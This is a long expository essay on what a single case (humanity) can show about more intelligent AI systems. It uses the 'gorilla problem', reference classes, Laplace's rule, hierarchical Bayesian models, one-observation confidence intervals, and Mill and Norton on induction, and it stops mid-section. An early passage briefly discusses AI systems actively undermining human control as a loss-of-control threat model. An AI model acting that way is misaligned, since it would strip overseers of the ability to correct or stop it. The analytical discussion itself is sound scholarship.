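# Arguments from a sample of one: what the human case can and cannot show about more intelligent systems

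## What is an argument from a sample of one?

An argument from a sample of one draws a conclusion from a single known case about things nobody has observed. People argue this way when something has happened only once as far as anyone knows, such as the origin of life or the rise of a species that builds radio telescopes. Such arguments are common in discussions of artificial intelligence because humans are the only creatures known to have a technological civilisation, and the only ones that control what happens to most other large animals.

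The plainest example involves gorillas. Humans are the most intelligent species on Earth, and humans decide what happens to gorillas, so a machine more intelligent than humans would decide what happens to humans. The computer scientist Stuart Russell calls this the gorilla problem. "Their species has essentially no future beyond that which we deign to allow," he told the NZ Herald, speaking of the apes. Russell (2022), in *If We Succeed*, gives a more careful version. Intelligence gives humans power over other species; people will build systems with superhuman intelligence; therefore people face the problem of retaining power over entities far more powerful than themselves. (This conclusion is weaker than the popular one. Someone who faces a problem may still solve it.)

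### The parts of the argument

In the gorilla argument, the case is humans, and the trait is control over what happens to other species. The target, the unobserved thing the argument is about, is a future AI system. The two are linked by a reference class, the group to which someone assigns a case to draw a conclusion from it. Here that group is something like "beings more intelligent than everything around them". Humans belong to it now and the AI system would belong to it later, so whoever accepts the argument expects the system to have the trait too.

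These parts are not sharply defined. Russell himself denies that AI capabilities fall on a single scale of intelligence, since a search engine remembers very well but cannot plan, and the reverse is true of a chess program. "More intelligent than humans" therefore has to be defined before anyone can tell whether a given system belongs in the class. The line between human and animal intelligence is also unclear. *A reassessment of the "hard-steps" model for the evolution of intelligent life* (2024) describes a continuum of cognitive complexity across animals, with tool use in crows and problem-solving in both primates and non-primates. It adds that anthropologists struggle to find a single uniquely human trait that explains human technology.

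The machine counterpart of human control over gorillas is usually called loss of control, a situation in which people can no longer correct, stop or overrule AI systems whose actions matter to them. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) includes cases where people passively cede control and cases where AI systems actively undermine it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) concentrates on the active kind and lists three conditions for it: the systems must have the capabilities, they must have a propensity to use them against human control, and people must deploy them where they have the opportunity. Superior intelligence bears most directly on capability, so even if the gorilla argument succeeds, it leaves the questions of propensity and opportunity largely open.

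*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) argues that much of this literature never defines control. It defines control as the ability to set attainable goals and reliably achieve them, which humans could lose through disruption alone, without any AI system gaining it. This account arguably fits the gorillas better, because they never had control over humans but did lose forest, often to people who had no particular interest in gorillas.

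### Why eight billion people can count once

A sample of one is a body of evidence that contains only one independent instance of the trait in question, however many individuals share it. This is how about eight billion humans can be called a sample of one. Similarly, a million copies of a false newspaper report are not independent, so they make the report no more credible than a single copy does.

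Statisticians have a formula for this. Suppose someone makes *n* observations, and any two of them have correlation ρ. For the purpose of estimating an average, the effective sample size is

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (n-1)\rho}$$

Eight billion observations have an effective sample size of eight billion if they are uncorrelated, about two if their correlation is 0.5, and one if they are perfectly correlated.

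In biology, the correlation comes from shared ancestry. The biology company Arcadia Science (2025) gives the example of measurements from 200 species. If the species were independent, the sample size would be 200, but if they all descend from two ancestral species, the effective sample size may be far smaller, because each ancestor passed its traits to its descendants. Biologists therefore count independent origins, the separate occasions on which a trait evolved. Every living human inherited the human brain and the capacity for language from the same ancestral population, so humanity is one data point about what happens when such a species evolves. Including Neanderthals would not add a second, at least for traits that they and modern humans both inherited from their common ancestor.

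How large a sample humans provide depends on the question. Eight billion people are a very large sample for studying how height varies with diet. History also provides several cases of people taking up farming independently, in different parts of the world. But humans are the only case of a whole species coming to dominate the others.

### Four uses of a single case

People want different things from a single case, and some of them are much easier to get than others.

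The least demanding use of a single case is to show that something is possible, which philosophers call an existence proof. Human brains exist, so some arrangement of matter can produce general intelligence at the human level, and no second example is needed to show this. An existence proof succeeds if the case is genuine and the claim doesn't go beyond what the case shows. Russell asks what evidence there could be that no physically possible arrangement of atoms can outperform the human brain. This is a fair question, but the brain is an existence proof only of performance at its own level. Anyone arguing that higher performance is possible has to rely on the absence of a known obstacle and on separate facts about computers, such as their speed and memory.

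Estimating how common something is takes a good deal more. One needs to know how many chances the thing had to happen, and how this particular case came to notice. Humans are one species among millions, which makes their kind of intelligence look very rare. They also live on the only planet known to have life, and there the success rate is one out of one. *Paleontological Tests* (2007) recounts a debate over the Drake equation, a formula for the number of civilisations in the galaxy that people might detect by radio. Most of the invited experts assumed that life, once started, would get smarter and smarter until it hit upon the idea of a radio telescope. The palaeontologist George Gaylord Simpson had argued in 1964 that humans were a quirk of evolution on Earth, and that nobody should expect to find humanoids elsewhere. Both sides had the same one example of a technological species. To make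 progress they needed evidence about other lineages that had the opportunity to evolve human-like intelligence, and about how many of them took it. (They also had to allow for a selection effect, since only a fairly intelligent species can hold the debate.)

Someone may instead want to know what caused the trait. Humans control the fate of other species. They also have large brains, language, free hands, long childhoods and a habit of cooperating with strangers. Because these all occur together in the only case there is, that case alone cannot show which of them gave humans this control. The same difficulty arises with simpler traits. Mammals have both hair and mammary glands, but each evolved only once, so, as *Evolutionary sample size and consilience in phylogenetic comparative analysis* (2021) points out, nobody can say that their evolution was correlated. To support a causal claim, researchers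 need other cases to compare, with or without the trait, such as an animal with a large brain and no language. Without such cases, they need a mechanism they understand well from other work, or an experiment that changes one factor and leaves the rest alone.

The gorilla argument also uses the human case as an analogy, with AI systems as the target. An analogy succeeds if the case and the target share the features that produce the trait, and if no difference between them prevents the trait in the target. The causal problem therefore applies here too, since a person who does not know what gave humans control cannot know whether an AI system will have the same features. *Understanding Human Intelligence through Human Limitations* (2020) names three limits on human minds: people have short lives to learn in, they have limited computation, and they cannot transfer the contents of one brain to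 another. Machines need not share these limits, and engineers can copy what one system has learned directly into the next. Depending on what the limits had to do with human control, these differences could weaken the gorilla argument, because they make machines unlike humans, or strengthen it, because they favour machines.

Much confusion comes from switching between these uses. The human case shows that a more intelligent species *can* end up controlling the others. A writer who concludes that more intelligent things *usually* end up in control is making a claim about frequency, and needs evidence of how often that happens.

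### The reference class problem

In 1876 the logician John Venn considered the chance that John Smith, a fifty-year-old Englishman with tuberculosis, would live to sixty-one. One could estimate it from the share of fifty-year-old Englishmen who reach that age or from the share of people with tuberculosis who do, and the two figures will differ. Smith has indefinitely many properties, so he belongs to indefinitely many classes, each with its own survival rate. Hans Reichenbach, a philosopher of science, later named this the problem of the reference class. To find a probability for a single future event, one must first put the event into a class, and different classes yield different probabilities.

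In 2007 the philosopher Alan Hájek argued that this difficulty arises for other accounts of probability as well as for frequentism, which defines probability as how often something happens within a class. On the classical interpretation, probability is a share of equally possible outcomes, and somebody has to decide how to divide up the outcomes. On the logical interpretation, it is the degree to which a body of evidence supports a hypothesis, and somebody has to decide which evidence to include. On the propensity interpretation, it is the tendency of a physical set-up to produce a result, and somebody has to choose how to describe the set-up. Subjectivists treat probabilities as degrees of belief. They can avoid the problem by permitting any internally consistent set of beliefs, but Hájek objects that accounts which escape this way are "no-theory" theories, because they leave it unclear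 why probability should guide anyone's decisions. Once subjectivists add constraints that would make probability a useful guide, they have to choose a class again.

Hájek thinks part of the problem has an answer. If the question is what John Smith's probability of survival *really* is, he replies that probability is always conditional. Smith has one probability of survival given that he is English and fifty, and another given that he is consumptive, but no unconditional probability beyond these. Smith still needs to know which conditional probability to act on when he decides how much to save for his sixties, and Hájek concedes that this epistemological problem remains.

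Doctors face the reference class problem whenever they give a prognosis. *Reference Class Problem and Probabilities in the Individual Case* (2023) argues that calling the prognosis a degree of belief does not help, because the difficulty is in deciding which objective considerations ought to constrain that belief. According to *Resolving the Reference Class Problem at Scale*, statistical tools can efficiently minimise the problem across many simultaneous predictions, but cannot solve it for an individual one. A hospital with thousands of patients can find out which ways of grouping them predict well, but there is no comparable record of species that built machines more intelligent than themselves.

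In Bayesian reasoning, the choice of class affects the prior, which is the probability a person gives a hypothesis before counting the evidence at hand. They then adjust the prior by the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the evidence if the hypothesis is true divided by its probability if a rival is true. A ratio of 1 means that the evidence favours neither.

### One species, four descriptions

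Humans, like John Smith, can be classed in more than one way. If they are classed as the most intelligent animal, the gorilla argument follows, and a more intelligent machine is next in line for the top place. If they are classed as primates, it is no longer clear that anything follows. Primates compete for rank, food and mates, and human domination of other species perhaps grew out of those appetites. An AI system has no such ancestry, so it falls outside the class. On this description, the human record gives no reason to expect that an AI system will seek control, and no assurance that it won't.

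Humans also have cumulative culture, which means that they pass on knowledge and improve it across generations until it exceeds what one individual could discover. A lone human without that inheritance is not a very formidable animal. If culture put humans in charge, a single brilliant machine working in isolation might have little power, while a large population of machines that pool what they learn might have a great deal. Russell expects every general-purpose AI system to have access to all the knowledge and skills of the human race, in which case the machines would not have to start from nothing.

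One can also describe humans as a product of natural selection, which favoured traits that spread genes but still produced people who use contraception. Someone who starts from this description will worry less about rank and more about whether training gives AI systems goals their developers never intended.

All four descriptions are true, and the human case does not favour any of them over the others. For example, one hypothesis is that intelligence brings control, and a rival is that cumulative culture does. Because humans have plenty of both, it is about equally probable under either hypothesis that they would end up in control of gorillas, so the likelihood ratio is close to 1.

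A sensible rule for choosing a reference class is to pick cases that match on the features that affect the outcome. An estate agent valuing a house, for example, looks at the prices of houses with a similar number of bathrooms and ignores the colour of the owners' eyes. The agent knows that bathrooms matter because prices vary with them across a great many sales. A sample of one has no variation, so the human case cannot show which human features affect the outcome and which are irrelevant. Evidence on that has to come from other cases, such as animals that have some of the features and lack the rest.

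## How much can a single observation tell us, in numbers?

Suppose someone settles on a reference class anyway, and the one member they have examined has the trait. Let *p* be the proportion of the class that has the trait. This case is an existence proof that the trait is possible, so *p* isn't zero, however many later cases lack it.

About the other values of *p*, one case gives evidence only by degrees. If someone picks a member at random, the chance that it has the trait is *p*, so the likelihood ratio between two values of *p* is simply one divided by the other. A single success favours "every member has it" over "half of them do" by 2 to 1. It favours "every member has it" over "one in a million does" by a million to one. One random draw is therefore powerful evidence that a trait is not extremely rare, and feeble evidence about whether it is common or universal. (Much depends on the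 words "at random", and in the human case they are hard to defend.)

### Laplace's rule of succession

A likelihood ratio gives a probability only when combined with a prior. In the eighteenth century, the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace chose a uniform prior, under which every value of *p* between 0 and 1 is equally probable. Under this prior, there is a 30% probability that *p* lies between 0.2 and 0.5, because that range covers 30% of the interval from 0 to 1.

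Now suppose there are *n* independent trials, of which *s* are successes. For a given *p*, the probability of that record is proportional to $p^s(1-p)^{n-s}$. Since the prior is flat, the updated distribution of *p* has the same shape. The probability that the next trial succeeds is the average value of *p* under that distribution:

$$P(\text{next success}) = \frac{\int_0^1 p^{s+1}(1-p)^{n-s}\,dp}{\int_0^1 p^{s}(1-p)^{n-s}\,dp} = \frac{s+1}{n+2}$$

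This is the rule of succession, which is equivalent to adding one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to the record and then taking the frequency of successes. Laplace applied it to the sunrise. Assuming the Sun had risen every day for 5,000 years, he calculated odds of about 1.8 million to one that it would rise tomorrow. He added that the odds are far higher for anyone who understands what makes the Sun rise. His rule is for someone who knows only the record and that both outcomes are possible.

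With one success in one trial, the updated density is $2p$, and three results follow from it.

- The probability that the next case has the trait is (1+1)/(1+2), or 2/3.
- The chance that a majority of the class has the trait is $1 - (1/2)^2$, or 3/4.
- The 95% lower bound on *p* is the value with only 5% of the probability below it. Solving $p^2 = 0.05$ gives about 0.22.

With a flat prior, a Bayesian who sees one success in one trial gets a 95% lower bound of 0.22 on *p*. A frequentist, who uses no prior, gets 0.05. The frequentist bound excludes every value of *p* that would have made a result this favourable less than 5% likely, and the chance of one success in one trial is *p* itself. The difference between 0.22 and 0.05 comes entirely from the flat prior. The two bounds also mean different things. The Bayesian is 95% sure, given this case, that *p* exceeds 0.22, whereas the frequentist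 has a procedure that will produce a false bound at most 5% of the time, whatever *p* is.

The probability given by Laplace's rule also depends on how many outcomes a person lists, so people who have observed only humans can get different answers. With *m* possible outcomes instead of two, the formula becomes $(s+1)/(n+m)$. Someone who thinks that a highly intelligent species either takes control of the others or doesn't will use *m* = 2 and give the next such species a 2/3 chance of taking control. Someone who distinguishes taking control, sharing it and falling under the control of others will use *m* = 3 and get 1/2. Someone who lists ten outcomes will get 2/11, about 0.18.

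### How far the prior drives the result

The flat prior belongs to a family of distributions called beta distributions. Beta(*a*, *b*) has a density proportional to $p^{a-1}(1-p)^{b-1}$, and the flat prior is Beta(1, 1). Updating is easy in this family, because each success adds 1 to *a* and each failure adds 1 to *b*. The probability of a success on the next trial is then

$$\frac{a+s}{a+b+n}$$

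so *a* and *b* act like counts of successes and failures that someone has already seen. The table repeats the one-success sum with four different priors.

| Prior | Probability of the trait before the case | Probability that the next case has it | Chance that a majority has it | 95% lower bound on *p* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beta(10, 10) | 0.50 | 0.52 | 0.59 | 0.35 |
| Beta(1, 1) | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.75 | 0.22 |
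| Beta(0.1, 0.1) | 0.50 | 0.92 | 0.94 | 0.45 |
| Beta(1, 99) | 0.01 | 0.02 | practically 0 | 0.004 |

Three of these priors start at even odds, but the same observation moves them to 0.52, 0.67 and 0.92 because they allow for different amounts of variety within the class. Someone with the Beta(10, 10) prior is already fairly confident that about half the members have the trait, so one more case matters about as much as the twenty-first toss of a coin. The Beta(0.1, 0.1) prior puts most of its weight near 0 and 1. Someone who holds it expects nearly all the members to be alike but doesn't know whether they have the trait, so one case is nearly enough to tell them.

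The Beta(1, 99) prior suits a person who expects the trait to be rare. The observation doubles this person's probability, a large update by most standards, but only from 1% to about 2%.

An estimate based on one observation mostly reflects the prior, but the choice of prior matters less with plenty of data. After 700 successes in 1,000 trials, the three priors that started at even odds all give 0.70 to two decimal places, and even Beta(1, 99) gives 0.64.

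### Bags of marbles

People regularly reason from something like the Beta(0.1, 0.1) prior, often with good reason. The philosopher Nelson Goodman gave an example in 1955. Someone empties several bags from a stack and finds that some hold only black marbles and others only white ones. They then draw one black marble from a new bag. Because each earlier bag held only one colour, this draw is strong evidence that every marble in the new bag is black. Without the earlier bags, it would be weak evidence about the rest of the marbles. Goodman called the general belief that each bag in the stack is uniform in colour an "overhypothesis".

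Kemp, Perfors and Tenenbaum (2007), in *Learning overhypotheses with hierarchical Bayesian models*, worked out how a person could learn such a belief from data. A hierarchical model has unknowns at more than one level. At the lower level, each bag has its own proportion of black marbles. At the upper level, β is the average proportion of black across the stack, and α determines how mixed the individual bags are. Each bag is nearly all one colour when α is small and resembles the stack as a whole when α is large. For two colours, the prior for a new bag is Beta(αβ, α(1−β)). The priors Beta(10, 10) and Beta(0.1, 0.1) therefore both have a β of one half, but α is 20 in the first and 0.2 in the second. Nobody has to pick α by hand, because the earlier bags provide evidence about it.

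Kemp and colleagues tested the model on a task adapted from a 1983 experiment by the psychologist Richard Nisbett and others. Participants in that experiment imagined visiting an island and meeting one brown-skinned, obese man from a tribe called the Barratos. They concluded that most Barratos were brown-skinned, but estimated that a much smaller proportion were obese. Many explained that members of a tribe tend to share a skin colour but differ in weight. They treated the same observation as strong evidence about the tribe's skin colour and weak evidence about how common obesity was.

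The hierarchical model reproduces this. Kemp and colleagues gave it data on 20 earlier tribes, with 20 members observed in each. Half the tribes were entirely brown-skinned and half entirely white, while the obesity rates ranged from 10% to 40%. After one brown-skinned, obese member of a new tribe, the model predicted that the proportion of brown-skinned members would be 0.99, but it needed many more observations to predict that most members were obese. They also ran a version that could not learn about variability, with α fixed at 1 and β at 0.5. That version predicted 0.75 for both traits, which matches the beta formula, (0.5 + 1)/(1 + 1) = 0.75. The difference between 0.75 and 0.99 came entirely from the 20 earlier tribes.

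A further simulation, by Kemp and colleagues, bears directly on the human case. They divided 64 marbles, half black and half white, among different numbers of single-coloured bags. With 32 marbles from each of two bags, the model learned a great deal about those two bags but little about bags in general. With two marbles from each of 32 bags, it became most confident that bags in general are uniform. With one marble from each of 64 bags, it learned nothing about how uniform they are. A single marble cannot be compared with another from the same bag, so one draw per bag cannot distinguish a set of uniform bags from a set of mixed ones, however many bags there are.

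Human dominance over other species is like one marble from one bag. Anyone who thinks it nearly settles what other highly intelligent beings would do must believe that such beings are alike in this respect, and must have learned that from other evidence. The philosopher John Norton argues that all inductive reasoning rests on background facts of this kind. People can learn from other bags how much things of a kind vary. Samples of the same chemical element have the same melting point, and animals of the same species make fairly similar calls, which is why a child who hears one horse neigh can reasonably conclude that horses neigh.

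The difficulty is deciding which stack the new bag came from. Kemp and colleagues built an extended model that sorts categories into kinds, each with its own pattern of variability. It learned that solid objects with the same name share a shape, while non-solid substances with the same name share a material. It could learn this because it saw two examples from each of several categories. "Beings more intelligent than everything around them" is a category with one known example, so nobody can check whether its members vary as little as samples of an element do in melting point or as much as members of a tribe do in weight.

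### A confidence interval from one measurement

Some traits are quantities, such as the roughly 300,000 years humans took to get from the first members of their species to the radio telescope. Suppose we want to estimate the average for technological species, and assume, generously, that these durations follow a normal distribution (the bell curve) with unknown mean μ and unknown standard deviation σ. The usual confidence interval for a mean is calculated from the variation among observations, and a single observation provides none. According to Rodríguez, in *Confidence Intervals From One Observation*, statistical folklore therefore holds that no finite interval is possible.

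Contrary to folklore, a single observation can give a finite confidence interval for the mean of a normal distribution, even when the variance is unknown. Gerard (2026), in *Constructing and extending n=1 Bayesian confidence intervals for location parameters*, credits Abbott and Rosenblatt with first documenting this in 1962. The result has resurfaced several times since. Portnoy (2019), in *Invariance, Optimality, and a 1-Observation Confidence Interval for a Normal Mean*, recalls that Charles Stein presented it to a class at Stanford in 1965 as "an amusing problem". Wall, Boen and Tweedie wrote it up for *The American Statistician* in 2001.

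The recipe is short. Before looking at the data, choose any number *A*. Then observe *x* and report the interval

$$x \pm t\,|x - A|$$

where *t* is a constant that depends on the confidence required. For 95% confidence it is about 9.68, and one can see why with a little algebra. The interval misses μ only if *x* lands more than *t* times as far from μ as from *A*. For that to happen, *x* has to fall in a small window around *A*. If *d* is the distance from *A* to μ, the window is about 2*d*/*t* wide. The chance of landing in it is roughly its width multiplied by the height of the bell curve at *A*, so

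$$P(\text{miss}) \approx \frac{2}{t}\cdot\frac{d}{\sigma}\,\varphi\!\left(\frac{d}{\sigma}\right)$$

where φ is the standard normal density. Nobody knows *d*/σ, but nobody needs to. If it is small, the curve is so broad that very little of it lies over the window. If it is large, *x* hardly ever strays as far as *A*. The worst case is in between, at *d* = σ, where the product of *d*/σ and φ is about 0.242. The chance of a miss is therefore never much more than 0.484/*t*, and setting this equal to 0.05 gives *t* ≈ 9.68. Gerard's software for these intervals uses the same expression, with the 0.484 written as $\sqrt{2/(\pi e)}$. Rodríguez gives a multiplier of 5 for 90% confidence, which also fits.

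With *A* = 0, the 95% interval for the radio telescope is 300,000 years plus or minus 2.9 million, or about −2.6 million to 3.2 million years. Since no species can build a telescope before it exists, we learn only that the average is below 3.2 million years. Even this limit depends on assuming a bell curve. Rodríguez also derives an interval for any symmetric distribution with a single peak. Its miss rate is at most 1/(1+*t*), so 95% confidence requires *t* = 19, which raises the upper limit to 6 million years.

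Besides being wide, the interval always contains *A*, because *t* is greater than 1. *Anytime-valid t-tests and confidence sequences for Gaussian means with unknown variance* (2023) points out that all the known intervals of this kind contain such a fixed value whatever the observation is. So if someone uses a guess about technological species as *A*, no single species could count against the guess. The interval also gets wider the more the observation differs from the guess, and shrinks to a point if the two coincide. The guarantee holds despite this seemingly absurd result, because it applies to the long run of uses and not to any particular one.

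Gerard explains that the apparent information comes from treating *A* as, in effect, a second observation. In a slightly better form of the interval, the centre is halfway between *x* and *A*, and the half-width for 95% confidence is about 9.65 times the distance between them. The ordinary interval for two real observations has the same form but a multiplier of 6.35, so inventing the second observation makes the interval about half as wide again. A cleverer method probably won't help much. Portnoy (2017), in *Some Theorems on Optimality of a Single Observation Confidence Interval*, searched for the intervals with the best guaranteed coverage for their expected length, and his numerical results indicate that above about 80% confidence a plain interval of this type is already the best.

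Rodríguez extends the method to σ, the spread of the class. With *A* at zero, we can be 95% confident that σ lies between 0 and 17|*x*|. The lower limit stays at zero unless we already know something about how far μ could be from *A*, measured in units of σ. How much a single marble could tell us depended on whether the marbles varied. One observation can put an upper limit on how much the members of a class vary, but without such knowledge it can't show that they vary at all.

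### The random draw

All these calculations assume that someone drew the case at random from the class. Laplace's rule uses this assumption when it sets the probability of seeing a success, given *p*, equal to *p*, and the frequentist bound of 0.05 uses the same step. Kemp and colleagues assume that the marbles come out of each bag independently and at random, and the confidence interval treats *x* as a random draw from the bell curve. LibreTexts' *One Sample Interval for the Mean* instructs students to describe how they took the sample and make sure that the technique was random before they rely on an interval.

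Official statisticians have trouble making inferences even from large samples when part of the population is left out. In cutoff sampling, an agency surveys only units above a certain size, such as the biggest firms in an industry. Dorfman (2012), in *Inference in Cutoff Sampling*, calls interval estimates from such surveys problematic. Statisticians who rely on the sampling design lack an adequate random design, and those who rely on a model worry that the missing units will bias it. Dorfman also describes some ways to make inferences despite these problems. But an agency usually knows roughly how many small firms there are and has some older figures for them, while we have no comparable information about intelligent species.

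The damage can be calculated. Suppose that a member with the trait has a chance $q_1$ of coming to anyone's notice, and a member without it has a chance $q_0$. Given that someone has noticed one member, the probability that it has the trait is

$$\frac{p\,q_1}{p\,q_1 + (1-p)\,q_0}$$

Under random sampling the two chances are equal, the expression reduces to *p*, and Laplace's sum goes through. If members with the trait are ten times as likely to come to notice, the same flat prior and the same single success give 0.56 for the next case instead of 0.67. If members without the trait never come to notice, $q_0$ is zero and the expression equals 1 for every value of *p* above zero. Then every likelihood ratio between those values is 1, including the one that stood at a million to one, and each prior in the table stays where it started. (The existence of any case at all may still count a little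 against very small values of *p*, since a small class might have produced none.)

Humans are much closer to this last situation than to a random draw from the universe's intelligent species. They are the only case available, and they can observe themselves partly because they have the traits in question. In the extreme form of this effect, observers could not have existed without the thing they observe.

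Laplace's argument also fails at its last step when the target is an AI system. That step gives the next case probability *p* of having the trait, which treats it as another draw from the same urn. Even if humans were a fair sample of intelligent animals, the urn they were drawn from did not contain a machine that engineers have yet to build.

A Bayesian can reply that the calculation requires only a person whose beliefs would stay the same if the known and unknown cases were swapped, not a physical lottery. Someone who knew nothing about humans or AI systems except that both were highly intelligent could be in that position, and 2/3 would then be a defensible probability. But real people know that humans evolved, that engineers train AI systems, and that humans raised the question. Anyone who thinks these facts might matter to the outcome can't treat the two cases as interchangeable, and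 so can't use the rule of succession as it stands.

The human case refutes "this is impossible" without requiring a random draw or a prior. If *p* were zero, there would be no case to notice, whatever the odds of noticing one.

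## When does one case justify a general conclusion?

Some of the conclusions people draw from a single case are among the safest in science, even though people rarely choose their cases at random. The philosopher John Stuart Mill puzzled over this in *A System of Logic, Ratiocinative and Inductive* (1843), using the example of a chemist who announces a new substance and describes its properties. Others assume that every sample will have those properties, even if the chemist examined only one. They want the experiment repeated only if they suspect the chemist made a mistake in carrying it out.

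Mill thought that all the black crows anyone had ever seen would not outweigh one reliable witness who had caught and examined a grey one in some unexplored region. (Hooded crows, which are largely grey, are common in Scotland and Ireland.) He asked why one instance is sometimes enough to justify a general conclusion, when countless agreeing instances sometimes count for so little. Whoever can answer that, he wrote, "knows more of the philosophy of logic than the wisest of the ancients".

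Mill compared two beliefs that Europeans had held for thousands of years without meeting an exception. One was that all swans are white, which turned out to be false. The other was that all men's heads grow above their shoulders, which Mill saw no reason to give up, although the Roman naturalist Pliny had reported otherwise. Most people would say birds are more likely to vary in colour than men in the position of their heads. Mill agreed, but thought nobody could explain why without a proper theory of induction, which is reasoning that goes beyond what the evidence entails.

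He did say that before we conclude something is always true because we have never met an exception, we need reason to believe we would have heard of any exceptions. Europeans had no such reason with swans until they had looked in Australia.

Mill's answer starts from Archbishop Richard Whately's idea that every induction has an unstated premise. Someone who concludes that all people are mortal because John and Peter are mortal is assuming that what is true of John and Peter is true of all people. Mill traced such premises back, step by step, to the principle that the course of nature is uniform, which he thought was itself a generalisation from experience. But he knew that nature is not uniform in every respect. Nobody expects the same weather every year or the same dreams every night. In a footnote he added that the uniformity need only hold within the class of things in question, so astronomers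 could still predict the planets even if wind and weather were pure chance.

### Bismuth and wax

Norton (2003) takes up Mill's question in *A Material Theory of Induction* by comparing two arguments. One is that some samples of bismuth melt at 271°C, so all samples of bismuth do. The other is that some samples of wax melt at 91°C, so all samples of wax do. The first is so safe that chemistry textbooks report melting points from a few samples, while the second is fragile. Both have the form "some As are B, therefore all As are B", so their form cannot explain why the first is better.

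Norton attributes the difference to facts about the two materials. Bismuth is an element, and samples of an element are generally alike in their physical properties. "Wax" is a name for various mixtures of hydrocarbons, so we have no reason to expect all waxes to melt at the same temperature. Norton calls a fact that permits such an inference its *material postulate*. Each such fact covers only part of the world, hence his slogan that all induction is local. The fact about elements also covers only some of their properties. Two pieces of bismuth with the same melting point can differ in shape and location. Even the melting points of an element's samples are only generally alike, because sulphur comes in several forms that melt at different temperatures.

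It is hard to repair the form by requiring that the As belong to a uniform class. Unless we mention particular facts about bismuth and wax, it is hard to say what "uniform" means, except that generalising about the class works. The same problem arises with "grue", a word invented by Nelson Goodman, who also devised the example with the bags of marbles. Something is grue if it is green and is examined before a certain future date, or if it is blue and is not examined before then. Every emerald examined so far is both green and grue, so the argument that all emeralds are grue is as good in form as the argument that they are all green. Yet nobody expects the emeralds not examined by then to be blue. Philosophers have tried to exclude words like "grue" by allowing generalisations only about natural kinds, the divisions that exist in nature rather than in our habits of description. But they commonly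 explain a natural kind as one that supports induction, so, as Norton complains, the rule permits generalising only where generalising works.

### What Marie Curie knew

Norton's best example is a generalisation that hardly anyone noticed. In June 1903 Marie Curie presented her ninety-four-page doctoral dissertation on radioactive substances. She had carried out several thousand crystallisations to separate radium chloride from barium chloride, and several tons of ore residue had yielded only a few tenths of a gram of radium. She wrote only a few sentences on the form of the crystals, reporting that they were elongated needles that looked exactly like those of barium chloride. She did not treat the small sample as a problem, and neither did the physicist Ernest Rutherford, who ten years later stated as a general truth that radium salts crystallise in the same form as the corresponding salts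 of barium.

*The Material Theory of Induction* (2021), Norton's book on the subject, explains why they had no need to. By 1903 chemists had studied crystals for more than a century, and much of that work had gone into finding out which properties of a crystal one can generalise. Shape is not one of them, since common salt usually forms cubes but can form octahedra in the presence of urea. The cubes and octahedra both have three perpendicular axes of equal length, which places them in the same crystallographic system. Barium chloride belongs to a different system, with three unequal axes, two of which meet at a slant. Curie in effect claimed that radium chloride belongs to that system too.

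Curie could generalise to all radium chloride because of a principle that goes back to the French mineralogist René Just Haüy. McCaskey (2020), in *Reviving Material Theories of Induction*, summarises it as the principle that all specimens of a chemical form the same sort of crystal. Some chemicals form more than one sort, so Curie's conclusion was very probable but not certain. McCaskey thinks Norton makes too much of this one principle. Curie had handled radium chloride and barium chloride side by side for years, and her husband Pierre was a specialist in crystals, so she had much other knowledge to draw on. This correction is quite compatible with Norton's theory, because it adds facts about the substances rather than a new form of argument.

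McCaskey objects that if Haüy's principle had no exceptions, Curie's inference would have been a deduction, because the principle and one sample would together entail the conclusion. Chemists who explained away the last exception to a rule would therefore have switched from induction to deduction, although they had done the same kind of work all along. Norton accepts this and sees nothing wrong with it. On his account, the chemists took their risk earlier, when they accepted the rule, and do not have to take it again. Moving the risk to the rule is useful in practice, whatever one calls the inference. Chemists cannot easily judge how reliable it is to reason from "some" to "all", but they can test Haüy's principle on as many other substances as they like.

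A Bayesian might reply that Norton has merely described a well-informed prior. Norton works through the sum. Let *H* be the hypothesis that all samples of a new salt belong to the system that the first one did, and let *q* be the chance that any given sample would show that system if *H* were false. Then *n* agreeing samples multiply the odds on *H* by

$$\frac{1}{q^{\,n}}$$

With enough samples this outweighs almost any prior, but Curie had only a few. With one sample, the odds rise a hundredfold if *q* is 0.01 and only double if it is 0.5, and choosing between those values of *q* requires knowing how salts vary. Norton concludes that the probabilities give an illusion of precision and hide the chemistry that actually justifies the inference. This seems to undervalue the mathematics a little, since the hierarchical models of the previous section offer one way to turn knowledge of other tribes,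 or other salts, into a figure for a new one. But that knowledge still has to come from outside the single sample.

### Where the facts come from

Haüy's principle and the uniformity of the elements are themselves generalisations. If every induction needs a fact to justify it, and people learn such facts by induction, then those inductions need further facts to justify them, and so on. This is a version of a problem traditionally credited to the eighteenth-century philosopher David Hume, who asked what could justify induction without assuming that induction works.

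According to Norton, a licensing fact is supported by other facts, which have their own evidence. If it rested on a universal truth that people know without any experience, induction would not be local, and if it rested on the conclusion that someone is trying to establish, the argument would be circular. Tracing a licensing fact back to earlier facts starts a regress, but Norton denies that the regress is harmful, because it only lists the reasons that scientists have for what they believe. By contrast, defending a *rule* of induction by its record of success requires a second rule to generalise from the record, then a third to defend the second, and nobody has ever carried out such a programme.

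The regress has to stop somewhere. Norton suggests that it may end in brute facts of experience, though he admits that philosophers haven't settled whether that notion makes sense. He therefore claims only that nobody has shown the regress to be harmful. He leaves the question of how inductive support fits together on a large scale to another volume.

Norton's account does not solve Hume's problem. For arguments from a single case, the main risk is the circular option he describes. When a class has only one known member, it is easy to treat that member as evidence that members of the class are alike, and then to rely on that likeness to generalise from it. A conclusion drawn from one sample of bismuth avoids this circle because the fact that licenses it rests on work with dozens of other elements. Where only one member is known, avoiding the circle requires a fact about some wider class or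 a theory that applies to the narrower one.

### An imaginary island

Nisbett, Krantz and colleagues (1983) quoted Mill's question and proposed that much of the answer lies in people's beliefs about how much things of a given kind vary. They tested this on 46 psychology students at the University of Michigan, most of whom had never taken a statistics course. Each student imagined exploring the island where the obese tribesman lived and estimated how common various properties were there.

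Besides the tribesman, the explorer found a blue bird called the shreeble, which nested in a eucalyptus tree, and a rare element called floridium. The floridium burned with a green flame and conducted electricity when drawn into a filament. Some students read about one example of each thing, some about three and some about twenty, and all the examples of a given thing had the same properties. They then estimated, for example, what percentage of all floridium on the island would conduct electricity and what percentage of the tribe's men would be obese, and they explained each answer.

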